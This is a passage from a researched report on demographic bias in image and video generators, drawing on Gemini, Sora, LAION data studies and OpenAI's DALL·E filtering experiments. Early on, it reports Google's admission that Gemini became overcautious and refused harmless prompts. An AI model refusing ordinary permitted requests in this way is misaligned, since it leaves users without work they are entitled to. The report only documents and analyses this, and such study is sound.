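Google let its Gemini app generate images of people in early 2024 and withdrew the feature about three weeks later. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reported a surge of complaints about historically inaccurate pictures of people of colour, and said critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke". Fortune (2024) reported that the pictures included racially diverse Nazis.

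In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. He wrote that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that over time the model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Together, these two faults produced images that Raghavan called embarrassing and wrong.

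Developers rarely identify the stage of development at which a bias arose, but Google did here. The bias came from a correction that Google applied when it built the feature on top of an existing image model, Imagen 2. However, Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning changed users' prompts, the image model or both, and Google published no comparison of the product with and without the tuning.

Google cofounder Sergey Brin instead said the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing". Poor testing explains why the fault reached the public, but not how it arose. The test prompts seem to have had a gap, since a tester who had asked for German soldiers of the 1940s would probably have seen the problem at once.

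A correction of this kind requires developers to decide what mix of people to aim for and which prompts to apply it to. In 2022, OpenAI chose the world's population as its target mix. Google applied its correction to the wrong prompts, because showing a range of people suits "someone walking a dog" but misrepresents a particular army. Leaving prompts alone would not solve the problem, because the training data and the earlier stages would then determine who appears, and Naik and Nushi's results show that the resulting mix can be far from the real workforce.

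### Whether newer models are fairer

*Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* offers some good news. Its authors tested 103 models that developers and hobbyists had published on Hugging Face between August 2022 and December 2024. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* uses 100 prompts for random objects, with three images for each, and combines three measurements into one score:

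$$B = -\left[\ln D + \ln(1-H) + \ln(1-M)\right]$$

Here $D$ is high when unrequested objects appear about equally often, rather than a few appearing constantly. $H$ is the average mismatch between the objects in the prompt and those in the picture, and $M$ is the share of pictures in which a classifier can't find the requested object. A higher $B$ means more bias.

General-purpose "foundation" models averaged −1.60, while models tuned for art or animation averaged about −1.15. Over the period, foundation models' scores improved, while those of art and animation models got worse. Stable Diffusion improved from −1.64 in version 1.4 to −1.69 in version 2.1 and −1.77 in the large version of 3.5, but Stable Diffusion XL, released between the last two, scored worse, at −1.45.

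This score is weak evidence of how models depict people. A model tuned to draw anime characters scores worse if it adds one to a picture of an apple, even though it is doing what its maker wanted. A model could also draw apples perfectly and still depict every CEO as a white man. The gap between general and style-tuned models suggests that tuning narrows the output, but the models also differ in age, size and training data, so the comparison can't confirm this.

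Li, Shi and colleagues, in *T2ISafety*, did measure who appears. They gave 15 models 236 neutral prompts about people and used a classifier to label gender, age and race. Their score compares the output with equal shares:

$$F = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln n}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of group $i$ and $n$ is the number of groups. The score is 0 when all groups have equal shares and 1 when everyone belongs to the same group. With the benchmark's five racial groups, a model would score about 0.20 if 57% of its people belonged to one group and the rest were evenly divided, and 0.83 if that group made up 95%.

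Race had the worst score of the three attributes in all 15 models, ranging from 0.20 for Stable Diffusion 3 to 0.83 for PixArt-α. The first Stable Diffusion models, which are older than PixArt-α, scored about 0.3. Li and colleagues concluded that newer versions aren't necessarily fairer. Their figures support this for the field as a whole, although the newest Stable Diffusion model in the test had the best racial score. Gender scores varied between Stable Diffusion versions. They were 0.002 for version 1.5, 0.162 for version 2.1 and 0.008 for version 3.

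The most informative comparison is between Stable Diffusion XL and SDXL-Lightning, a faster model that another team derived from it. The race score worsened from 0.29 to 0.77, while the gender score improved from 0.09 to 0.02. Some part of the process of making the faster model probably narrowed the range of races, but the benchmark can't separate the effect of the speed-up method from that of the images used for it. Otherwise, the 15 models differ in too many ways to trace their scores to any one stage of development.

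### Sora

For WIRED's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025), journalists made 250 videos with OpenAI's video generator Sora in March 2025, ten from each of 25 short prompts. Every pilot, CEO, college professor, political leader and religious leader whose gender the journalists could judge was a man. Every flight attendant, nurse, receptionist and childcare worker was a woman. In the videos about jobs, half of the women smiled and none of the men did.

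Ten videos per job is a small sample. If none of ten pilots is a woman, the Wilson interval for women's true share still extends to 28%. The pattern across jobs is much stronger evidence, because finding no women in any of five jobs would be very unlikely if women made up even a fifth of the output.

Sora's ten videos for "A disabled person" all showed someone in a stationary wheelchair. Seven of its ten videos for "A fat person running" showed people who were clearly not fat, so Sora defaulted to another body type even though the prompt specified one.

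The prompt "An interracial relationship" produced seven Black couples and one couple who appeared to be white. The reporters then asked for one Black partner and one white partner. Half of the new videos matched the request, and the others showed two Black people, one in a white shirt and one in a black shirt. The prompt "A white person running" produced four videos of a Black runner in white clothes.

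Researchers suggested several causes to WIRED. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University thought that the training data might contain few interracial couples or that its labels might not use the word "interracial". William Agnew, also at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that generators often struggle to combine elements in a scene. The shirts fit Agnew's suggestion, but they would also fit captions that use "white" for clothes and rarely for people. WIRED couldn't test these ideas without access to the data or the model, so its results don't show which stage of development caused the bias.

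OpenAI replied that it has safety teams working on bias, and that it studies how to change its training data and adjust users' prompts to make the videos less biased. It gave no further details, except that Sora's output doesn't depend on what it might know about the user's identity. The company had already acknowledged the problem in Sora's system card, which warned that "overcorrections can be equally harmful". Reva Schwartz, an AI researcher, told WIRED that companies should test with a wide range of ordinary people instead of relying mainly on AI experts.

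Sun and colleagues studied Sora on a larger scale, with 30 videos for each of 17 jobs and seven awards. The strength of a job's association with men correlated at 0.93 with men's share of the real workforce in that job, and the equivalent figure for white people was 0.83. Sora therefore seems to reproduce how real jobs rank by these shares, much as DALL·E 2 did. But the measure of association is imperfect. Human raters saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos for each of three male-dominated jobs, yet the measured association with men was small to medium. Sun and colleagues think that work clothes interfered with the measurement.

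When the prompts included a sentence telling Sora to avoid bias, the videos shifted towards women and Black people, whichever group the job was associated with before. The sentence reduced the association of engineers with men, but it strengthened the association of nurses and primary-school teachers with women. Janitors and postal workers went from a slight association with white people to an association with Black people. For the Nobel Peace Prize, a slight association with women ($d = -0.10$) grew to $-0.23$ with one version of the sentence and $-0.26$ with another.

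Because only the prompt changed, the experiment shows that the added words caused the shift, but not where the original associations came from. Like the Gemini case, it also shows that a general corrective instruction can help with one prompt and do harm with another.

### Products tested in 2026

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on 28 January 2026. Each model made 400 images for each of four prompts that name a human being and nothing else. Software classed 96% of the people in Google's images and 97% of those in OpenAI's as white. It classed no one in Google's 1,600 images as Black or Asian.

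The two models had opposite defaults for gender, and OpenAI's depended heavily on the wording. The table gives the share of women.

| Prompt | Nano Banana | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |

The gender gaps are far too large for chance or ordinary labelling errors to explain, but the racial figures are less certain. Balestri measured skin colour on a ten-point scale from light to dark, and the people in Google's images for "a person" averaged 5.1, a medium tone. Some of the people the software classed as white might look Latino or Middle Eastern to a human viewer. Balestri suggests that blush and other make-up on the women's faces contributed to the darker readings.

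Balestri treated Google's and OpenAI's products as black boxes and doesn't claim to have found the cause. One suggestion is that Google overcorrected for an older male bias, while OpenAI's model stayed closer to its training data. If so, Google's correction changed gender but left race almost unchanged. That would be surprising, because Google had withdrawn a product two years earlier for showing too much racial variety. Alternatively, Google may have weakened its racial correction after that withdrawal. Balestri didn't test either explanation.

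The images came from the companies' APIs, so the people shown in images from the ordinary apps may differ. OpenAI warned in 2023 that DALL·E 3's safeguards sometimes differed between ChatGPT and the API, and that the results could differ too.

Evidence on current video generators is thinner. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* includes case studies of OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro and Google's Veo 3.1, which both produce sound as well as pictures. The case studies cover three stereotypes: that young people are more creative, that blind people rely on others, and that a truck driver is incompetent. The visual associations found in image generators persisted in the videos, and the dialogue and audio also conveyed bias. Case studies can't establish how often this happens or which stage is responsible. But they show that methods such as Sun and colleagues', which examine only frames,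 would miss a stereotype that a character speaks aloud.

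## How much of the bias is already in the collected images and captions?

Stability AI blamed Stable Diffusion's bias on its training data. That data came from a public collection, so researchers could check the claim, and they found that much of the gender skew was already in the captioned images. The evidence on race is weaker, and outsiders can't run the same checks on commercial models.

### How LAION-5B came together

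The collection behind Stable Diffusion began with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes software that searched the code of these pages for images with alt text and identified the language of each text. The software then downloaded the images and discarded very small files and texts of fewer than five characters. Finally, the team used CLIP to score how well each image matched its text and dropped the poor matches, which reduced about 50 billion pairs to just under 6 billion.

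Nobody chose the pictures one by one, but the collection rules excluded any picture without alt text. Website owners write alt text for blind visitors and search engines, so this rule probably favoured pictures from shops, news sites and picture agencies over those from family albums. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports that Pinterest was the largest source of Stable Diffusion's training data and that blogs hosted by WordPress supplied about 6.8%.

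In LAION-5B, 2.32 billion image-caption pairs have English captions, while more than 100 other languages share 2.26 billion. Chinese makes up 6.3% of that second group, or about 142 million pairs, a sixteenth of the English total. The remaining 1.27 billion captions, often names of products or places, have no clear language. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 were trained on the English pairs.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, studied an earlier and smaller collection from the same team. They counted captions that contained a country's name or adjective. Among pictures with people, about 602,000 captions mentioned India and 469,000 mentioned France, although India has about twenty times as many people. Africa, South America and Southeast Asia were also underrepresented relative to their populations. The count is rough because it includes phrases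 such as "French windows" and misses every picture whose caption names no country. It also doesn't show who took the pictures, and a photograph of Kenya may come from a British travel agent.

The team then used software to label nearly 200 million people in the pictures. It classed 42% as men and 35% as women, and the rest were unclear or appeared in mixed groups. It classed about 28% as white, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. For more than half, the software found no clear sign of race. Two human annotators agreed with each other about race only slightly more often than they agreed with the software.

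Girrbach and colleagues also looked at images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, such as "fraud" or "suspect". Compared with the whole collection, Black people's share of these images was 51% higher, Middle Eastern people's was about three times as high, and White people's was 22% lower. Not everyone pictured was a suspect, because the list includes "prosecution", which could match a photograph of a prosecutor. But training on these pairs still exposes a model to these faces and words together.

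### Does a larger collection help?

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, found a higher share of hateful captions in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, than in the smaller LAION-400M. They were testing some developers' argument that a dataset's size makes up for bad captions. A classifier for hateful, targeted and aggressive language flagged 0.298% of 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 0.344% of 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. At that rate, the whole of LAION-2B-en would contain about 8 million flagged captions.

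The classifier makes mistakes, such as giving a fairly high aggression score to a caption that begged readers to tell a man to burn his trousers. LAION's team also lowered the CLIP cut-off from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger collection, and this looser filter could explain some of the increase. The result is good evidence against assuming that bad captions become a smaller share of a collection as it grows, but it doesn't isolate the effect of growth.

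Birhane and colleagues also compared two CLIP models with the same architecture, one trained on each collection. Each model matched 597 portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts to one of eight labels, which included "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The model trained on the smaller collection labelled 14% of Black men "criminal", while the model trained on the larger one labelled 77.4% that way. For Black women, the share rose from 21.2% to 41.3%.

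The team warned that other labels or another architecture could reverse these results, and a later test supported the warning. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) found that more data made larger CLIP models more likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals, but smaller models less likely. Neither paper tested an image generator, so it remains unknown whether one trained on the larger collection would draw more Black people as criminals.

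### The bias amplification paradox

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) investigated why Stable Diffusion seemed to exaggerate the gender skew in its training data. For each of 62 occupations, they took 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned the job. They then generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and used CLIP to classify gender in both sets.

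If $T$ is the percentage of women in the training pictures for a job and $G$ is the percentage in the generated ones, the amplification is

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

A positive value means the output is further from an even split than the data. Seshadri and colleagues excluded jobs whose skew changed direction, such as from mostly women to mostly men. On average, Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplified the skew by 12.57 percentage points. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but 10% of those in the output.

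However, about 60% of the training captions mentioned gender, while the prompts never did. People also seem to mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. For example, the captions stated it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones.

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 pictures of mechanics, of whom 200 are women. At those rates, captions state gender for 136 of the women and 240 of the men. That leaves 624 pictures with captions that don't, and 64 of them, or 10.3%, show women. The prompt "a mechanic" resembles the captions in this group. If the generator draws 10% women, it amplifies the bias by 10 points compared with all 1,000 pictures, but by only 0.3 points compared with the 624. The pictures of the other 136 women mainly trained the model to respond to prompts like "a female mechanic".

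The real figures for engineers follow the same pattern. Women made up 40% of the engineers in pictures whose captions stated gender and 10% in pictures whose captions didn't. The share of women in the generated images matches the second figure.

Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison fairer by removing captions that stated gender, choosing the training captions closest in wording to the prompts, and finally using the training captions as prompts.

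| Training captions in the comparison | Prompts | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the job | Four test prompts | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | Four test prompts | 8.66 |
| Those closest in wording to the prompts | Four test prompts | 6.76 |
| Closest in wording, without gender words | Four test prompts | 4.35 |
| Any that mention the job | The same captions | 0.68 |

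Wording matters partly because it changes what a job title means. Randomly chosen training captions containing "president" referred to company bosses and a cricket official, among others, while a prompt with no added detail tended to produce images of heads of state. Training captions more similar to the prompt also referred mostly to heads of state.

The figure of 0.68 is a lower bound. Many of the captions specified a gender, and without those captions the amplification was 2.05 points. The model was also trained on the captions, so it may have partly reproduced the images paired with them. The fairer comparison left 4.35 points of amplification, with results ranging from 1.11 for the prompt "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Some real amplification may therefore remain, possibly from CLIP's text encoder, which OpenAI trained on unreleased data.

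This affects which remedies are likely to work, though it doesn't help a user who asks for an engineer and gets a man nine times out of ten. Adding pictures with the caption "female engineer" might do little to change the images generated for the prompt "an engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use, although they didn't train a model to test the idea.

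### How closely the output follows the data

Seshadri and colleagues' study covered 62 jobs. Girrbach and colleagues used their labels to compare data and output for more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each category, they took the LAION-400M pictures whose captions contained the word, kept those that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They then had Stable Diffusion generate pictures of the same category, aiming for 100 usable ones, and calculated the same share.

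A straight line fitted to these pairs of figures had an $R^2$ of 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4, so the women's share in the data accounted for almost two-thirds of the variation between categories in the output. For CLIP, $R^2$ ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on which pictures of men and women the team used. Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that co-occurrence in the data predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias.

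The 60–70% figure measures how well the data predicts differences between categories, not how much of the bias the data causes. It can miss a shift that affects every category. Suppose women make up 40%, 20% and 10% of the training pictures for three jobs, and a generator halves these shares to 20%, 10% and 5%. A straight line fits these figures perfectly, so $R^2$ is 1, even though the generator has made every skew worse. Seshadri and colleagues' measure does detect this kind of shift.

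Neither study retrained a generator on altered data, which would directly test whether the data causes the bias. Stable Diffusion's text encoder had already learned from another large collection of captioned pictures. If that collection linked the same jobs with men, the encoder could produce part of the correlation. Girrbach and colleagues also had to assume that LAION-400M resembles the subsets of LAION-5B used to train Stable Diffusion.

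Fitting straight lines accounts for little of the unexplained third, since curves raised $R^2$ by only one to three points. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that bias may also spread indirectly, when a word often appears beside another word that is linked to men or women. Errors in the labels and chance variation in the generated pictures would also lower the fit. The results for race were inconclusive because too few categories appeared often enough with people who weren't white.

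### What machine-written captions change

Both studies examined models that learned from alt text. Many developers now use recaptioning, in which a model writes new captions for the training images. OpenAI recaptioned images for DALL·E 3 and later videos for Sora. In an experiment for *i1* (2026), giving each image five model-written captions improved performance, especially when there were few images.

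Recaptioning could change the bias without changing the pictures. If a captioning model captioned all 1,000 mechanics in the earlier example as "a person", women would make up 20% of the pictures with gender-free captions, instead of 10.3%. If it always wrote "a man" or "a woman", no gender-free captions would remain, and the output for "a mechanic" would depend on how the network handled the missing gender. The result may depend on a line in the captioning model's instructions. Girrbach and colleagues asked theirs for objective detail but did not mention gender, and in their samples it sometimes wrote "a man" or "a woman" and sometimes only "a person".

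Captioning models also make mistakes and add stereotypes. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024), in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, compared short human captions with three sets of richer ones that language models had helped to write for the same photographs. The longest set of captions averaged 166 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, compared with 11 for the human captions. Its captions gave the wrong gender in 2.5% of cases, and 20.7% of them mentioned an object that wasn't there. In one example, the caption added a bowl of fruit and a family setting to a description of a girl eating at a table.

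The richer captions also contained more clues a classifier could use to predict the person's gender. The human captions served as the standard, so they scored zero by definition on this measure and on errors. Among the machine-assisted sets, the shortest, at 17 tokens, scored 1.2 for gender clues, while the longest scored 17.4. This suggests that the added detail matters, but the three sets also came from different methods. Hirota and colleagues then trained captioning models, not image generators, on each set.

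Another experiment points to a benefit of machine-written captions. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) compares CLIP models trained on these captions with models trained on alt text. With machine-written captions, accuracy at recognising gender rose from 47.1% to 70.8% for white women and from 20.3% to 36.9% for Black women. It fell from 88.8% to 73.7% for white men and from 93.0% to 87.2% for Black men, so the model had become less likely to classify people as men. Each model was trained on the best-matching 30% of its own image-caption pairs, so the images may have differed as well as the captions.

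In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found differences in accuracy, sentiment and word choice between captions for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. The differences were larger in the newer captioning systems tested. In Girrbach and colleagues' machine-written captions, crime-related words were rare, at 0.1% to 0.3%, but twice as common for people who looked Middle Eastern as for white people. Some of that gap may reflect what the pictures show, such as armed conflict. The machine-written captions were also more positive than the alt text, so recaptioning probably removes a lot of abuse but leaves some of the associations.

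Place names are as easy to lose as job titles. Alt text may say that a street is in Accra, but a captioning model that sees only the pixels may write "a busy street with market stalls". *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a partial remedy: the captioning model also reads the alt text and keeps specific names from it. This can't restore names missing from the alt text, and it could carry over the alt text's errors.

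None of these captioning studies trained two image generators on the same pictures, one with alt text and one with machine-written captions, and then counted who appeared in the output. The effect of recaptioning on representation in generated images is therefore still unknown.

### What outsiders can't check in commercial models

A researcher would need a commercial model's training images and captions to repeat Seshadri and colleagues' comparison on it. OpenAI, for example, describes its data only in general terms. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* points out that this secrecy makes it hard to tell whether DALL·E's results differ from other models' because of its data or its architecture.

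For OpenAI's current generators, outsiders don't know what share of the training pictures of CEOs show women, how often the captions state gender, or which countries the pictures come from. They also don't know what instructions the captioning model received about describing people.

LAION is an imperfect substitute for commercial training data, which may come from other sources and have captions that are almost entirely machine-written. Even if a commercial model's output showed the same skew as LAION, auditing the output couldn't establish that the skew came from the training data.

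## How do filters change who remains in the training data?

Developers filter what they collect before they train on it. If a filter removes a larger proportion of one group's pictures than of another's, it changes who appears in the training data. OpenAI showed in an experiment that this can change a generator's output. Most other evidence covers only the data, or models that recognise pictures rather than generate them.

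### The arithmetic of filtering

Let $s$ be a group's share of the pictures before filtering, $r$ the proportion of its pictures that the filter keeps, and $R$ the proportion of all pictures that it keeps. The group's share afterwards is

$$s' = \frac{s\,r}{R}$$

In a hypothetical dataset, women make up 40% of the pictures of executives. If a filter keeps 85% of the pictures of women and 90% of those of men, it keeps 88% overall, and women's share falls to 38.6% (0.40 × 0.85 / 0.88).

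A team could easily overlook a 1.4-point drop in women's share of the pictures after one filter. But seven filters with the same rates, none of which looks responsible on its own, leave only 32% of the pictures of women, compared with 48% of those of men, and reduce women's share to 30.9%.

A filter that removes few pictures can't much change each group's share of the whole collection. If it discards 2% of the pictures, a group's share can move by at most about two percentage points. But it could still eliminate a very small group, or remove most of the women from the pictures a model learns a particular word from. A filter that discards nearly everything could change the shares by almost any amount.

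Few teams publish how much data they remove at each filtering stage. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures for an open collection built to train image generators.

| Stage | Pictures left |
|---|---|
| Raw sources | 2.9 billion |
| After first cuts to the largest sources, removal of duplicates within each source, and merging | 121.1 million |
| After safety filters | 118.6 million |
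| After removal of duplicates across sources | 111.5 million |
| After removal of small pictures, blocked websites and watermarks | 103.8 million |

The first filters removed small images and images with low aesthetic scores. They kept only about 3% of the two largest sources, so they could have had a much larger effect on who appears in the data than the safety filters, which removed 2.1% of the merged pool.

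The team then had a vision-language model label about 5 million of the remaining pictures. European and North American settings dominated, and both the lightest and the darkest skin tones were scarce. Men and women were roughly balanced, but children and old people were less common than other adults. Aubin and colleagues attribute these skews largely to their sources. They labelled only pictures from the final collection, so measuring how much the filters added would require labelling a sample of the raw pictures in the same way.

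### OpenAI's experiment with DALL·E 2

Before training DALL·E 2, OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from a collection of hundreds of millions. It wrote a specification for each category, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples, and trained classifiers on them. People then labelled more pictures to correct the classifiers' mistakes.

The team chose these extra pictures in two ways. To reduce false alarms, labellers checked pictures that a classifier had flagged at a very sensitive setting, most of which were harmless. To find what the classifiers missed, the team trained hundreds of versions of them on different parts of the labelled data and noted which violent or sexual examples they tended to overlook. It then searched the collection for similar pictures and had people label those.

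OpenAI set the final cut-offs to catch nearly all the unwanted pictures, even if that meant removing many harmless ones. It reasoned that teaching a model something new later is easier than making it forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the collection, and most of the removed pictures did not violate OpenAI's content policy. People disagree about which pictures are sexual or violent, so different labellers might have produced a different filter.

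To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more images of men than women, while the filtered model generated images of men almost exclusively.

This is strong evidence that filtering caused the change, because the two models differed only in their training data. But OpenAI gave no counts for the prompt and did not report repeating the training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

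The company also counted words in the captions and found that the filters cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to 47.8% of their combined total. If women had appeared in 20% of the pictures of CEOs, the same rates would have reduced their share to 18.6%. These changes seem too small to explain a switch to almost all men. The filters may have removed women from pictures of executives at a higher rate than elsewhere, or the generator may have exaggerated a small shift, but OpenAI's figures don't show which.

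OpenAI offered two explanations for the uneven losses. The collection may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, or the classifiers may have been biased by how the team defined the categories or built the software. Other research supports the second explanation in general. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites Leu and colleagues' finding that explicit-content classifiers wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compares ways of removing harmful text from language models' training data, and reports that methods based on rules or classifiers also removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

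A better classifier would correct false alarms, but it would not fix an imbalance that arises because more of the pictures of women are sexual. If 10% of the pictures of women and 4% of those of men were sexual, even a perfect classifier would reduce women's share from 50% to 48.4%. Most of the pictures that OpenAI removed broke no rule, so false alarms probably caused much of the imbalance, although the company did not break down the false alarms by gender.

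### Reweighting the pictures that remain

OpenAI tried to undo the shift by making some of the remaining pictures count for more in training. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a collection that is half cats and half dogs. If there were 100 pictures of each, 50 cats and 25 dogs remain, so dogs fall from half to a third of the collection. Counting each dog picture twice restores the balance.

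A real collection has no list of every category that a filter might affect, so OpenAI estimated the weights. It drew equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered collections, then trained a classifier to predict which collection each picture came from. Let $u(x)$ be the share of pictures like $x$ in the unfiltered collection and $f(x)$ their share in the filtered one. Bayes' rule gives

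$$P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)=\frac{u(x)}{u(x)+f(x)}, \qquad P(\text{filtered}\mid x)=\frac{f(x)}{u(x)+f(x)}$$

Dividing the first by the second gives the weight:

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}=\frac{u(x)}{f(x)}$$

During training, the software multiplies each picture's error by its weight. Pictures like $x$ then count for $f(x)\times u(x)/f(x)=u(x)$, their share before filtering.

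For dogs, $u$ is 1/2 and $f$ is 1/3. An ideal classifier would give a dog picture a 60% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, so its weight would be 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A cat picture's weight would be 0.75. The 25 dog pictures would count as 37.5 pictures in total, and so would the 50 cat pictures. One dog picture would still count twice as much as one cat picture.

The method works only if the classifier is fairly crude. If it learned the filter's exact rule, it would give every picture that passed the same weight, because filtering made them all more common by the same factor, and the reweighting would change nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier, built on a small CLIP model, that could pick up broad categories but not the filter's exact decisions.

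After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had seen bias. In the weighted captions, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within 1% of their original values.

Reweighting corrects only the bias that the filter added. The unfiltered model already drew more men than women as CEOs, and reweighting is meant to restore that pattern. It also can't replace the variety in the deleted pictures, since it only makes the model learn more from the remaining pictures of women.

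For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. It wanted more training data and less bias against images of women. The people in early users' images were mostly women, but OpenAI published no comparison that could show whether the new filters were responsible.

Early versions of DALL·E 3 also sometimes produced suggestive pictures from harmless prompts, such as one about a person having a picnic. The problem was most noticeable in images of women. OpenAI added a classifier that checks the finished picture and steers a second attempt away from suggestive content if necessary. The rate of suggestive pictures fell to 0.7% on prompts chosen to provoke them. The looser training filters may have contributed, but OpenAI did not report testing this. Checking the output lets a developer keep more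 pictures of women in the training data, although the classifier could have its own gender bias.

### What a CLIP filter kept in DataComp

CLIP filters often discard far more than OpenAI's 5%. DataComp is a benchmark for comparing data-filtering methods, and its main collection, CommonPool, contains 12.8 billion image–text pairs. *Who's in and who's out?* used a small version with 12.8 million pairs and kept the 30% with the highest CLIP scores. It then compared the proportion that passed ($r$ in the formula above) across groups.

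The researchers searched the captions for identity words and checked the web addresses for signs of a country. They ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 pictures and studied the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. They also compared these faces' CLIP embeddings with those of reference photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race.

Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" passed the filter at much lower rates than captions with other identity words. According to Amazon's software, there were 42.1% more male than female faces before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so the female share of faces fell from 41.3% to 37.9%.

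With the second method, 608 of 2,444 female faces passed (24.9%), compared with 847 of 3,070 male faces (27.6%). Women's share of the faces fell from 44.3% to 41.8%. Both methods used the same pictures, so their agreement is a check on the gender labels but not an independent result.

The researchers call this pattern exclusion amplification: a filter removes a larger proportion of a group that was already underrepresented. Among people who appeared to be over 20, there were fewer women than men, and the women were less likely to pass the filter. The reverse was true among people who appeared younger.

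The pattern did not hold for race. White people made up 66.8% of the faces before filtering, but faces classed as Black passed at the highest rate and those classed as Asian at the lowest. The race labels are also less reliable. The method labelled race correctly in 90.6% of test photographs, but in only 65% of those showing Latina women.

Counting caption words would have misrepresented how the filter affected women. Captions with "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate, but only about a quarter of female faces passed. CLIP probably gives high scores to captions that name something visible, and many images of women have captions that don't. OpenAI's word counts are easier to interpret because its filters used only the images.

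The filter also favoured Western material. English captions made up 35.5% of the sample and passed 48% of the time. By the formula, their share rose to about 57%, while only about 20% of captions in other languages passed. This is expected because OpenAI trained CLIP on English text. Western European languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French had the next-highest pass rates.

Websites with non-Western country domains mostly had lower pass rates than Western ones. The gap was smaller among English captions but did not always disappear. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next. A picture agency's photograph captioned "smiling businesswoman in office" may therefore be more likely to pass than a photograph on a Kenyan company's website captioned only with the manager's name.

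These differences don't prove that CLIP reacted to people's gender or nationality, since some groups may appear more often on websites with detailed captions.

### Keeping only English captions

Some teams remove every image-caption pair whose caption isn't in English. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text much as CLIP does. They trained separate versions on English pairs only, on pairs from the whole web, and on the worldwide pairs with captions translated into English. They trained each version three times to allow for chance, using 10 billion pairs per run.

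| Recognition test | English only | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in ImageNet, a mostly Western collection | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Household items in homes across 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |

A model trained only on English data mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for Canada's CN Tower. It recognised 62.4% of the items in the richest group of homes but 29.9% in the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on translated worldwide data narrowed the gap to 27.4 points.

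Developers can overlook the harm of removing non-English captions because they often judge filters by results on ImageNet and similar collections, where removing those captions looks like an improvement. Pouget and colleagues avoided much of the trade-off by training a model first on worldwide data and then briefly on English data. It matched the English-only model on ImageNet and still recognised more landmarks. Training in the opposite order worked less well.

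CLIP filtering causes similar losses even among English captions. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared 5 billion English image-caption pairs selected by CLIP with an equally large random sample. Models trained on the selected pairs did better on Western tests and worse on tests of cultural diversity. A filter trained on multilingual web data also reduced cultural diversity, so the problem isn't unique to OpenAI's CLIP.

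Aubin and colleagues left out the non-English part of LAION-5B because they considered translation a more reliable source of other languages than noisy alt text. But translating English captions into Swahili doesn't restore pictures from Swahili websites; it only adds Swahili text.

These experiments measured recognition. A generator trained without images of the Milad Tower would probably draw it poorly, but neither study trained one to test this.

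### Sexualised depiction or erasure

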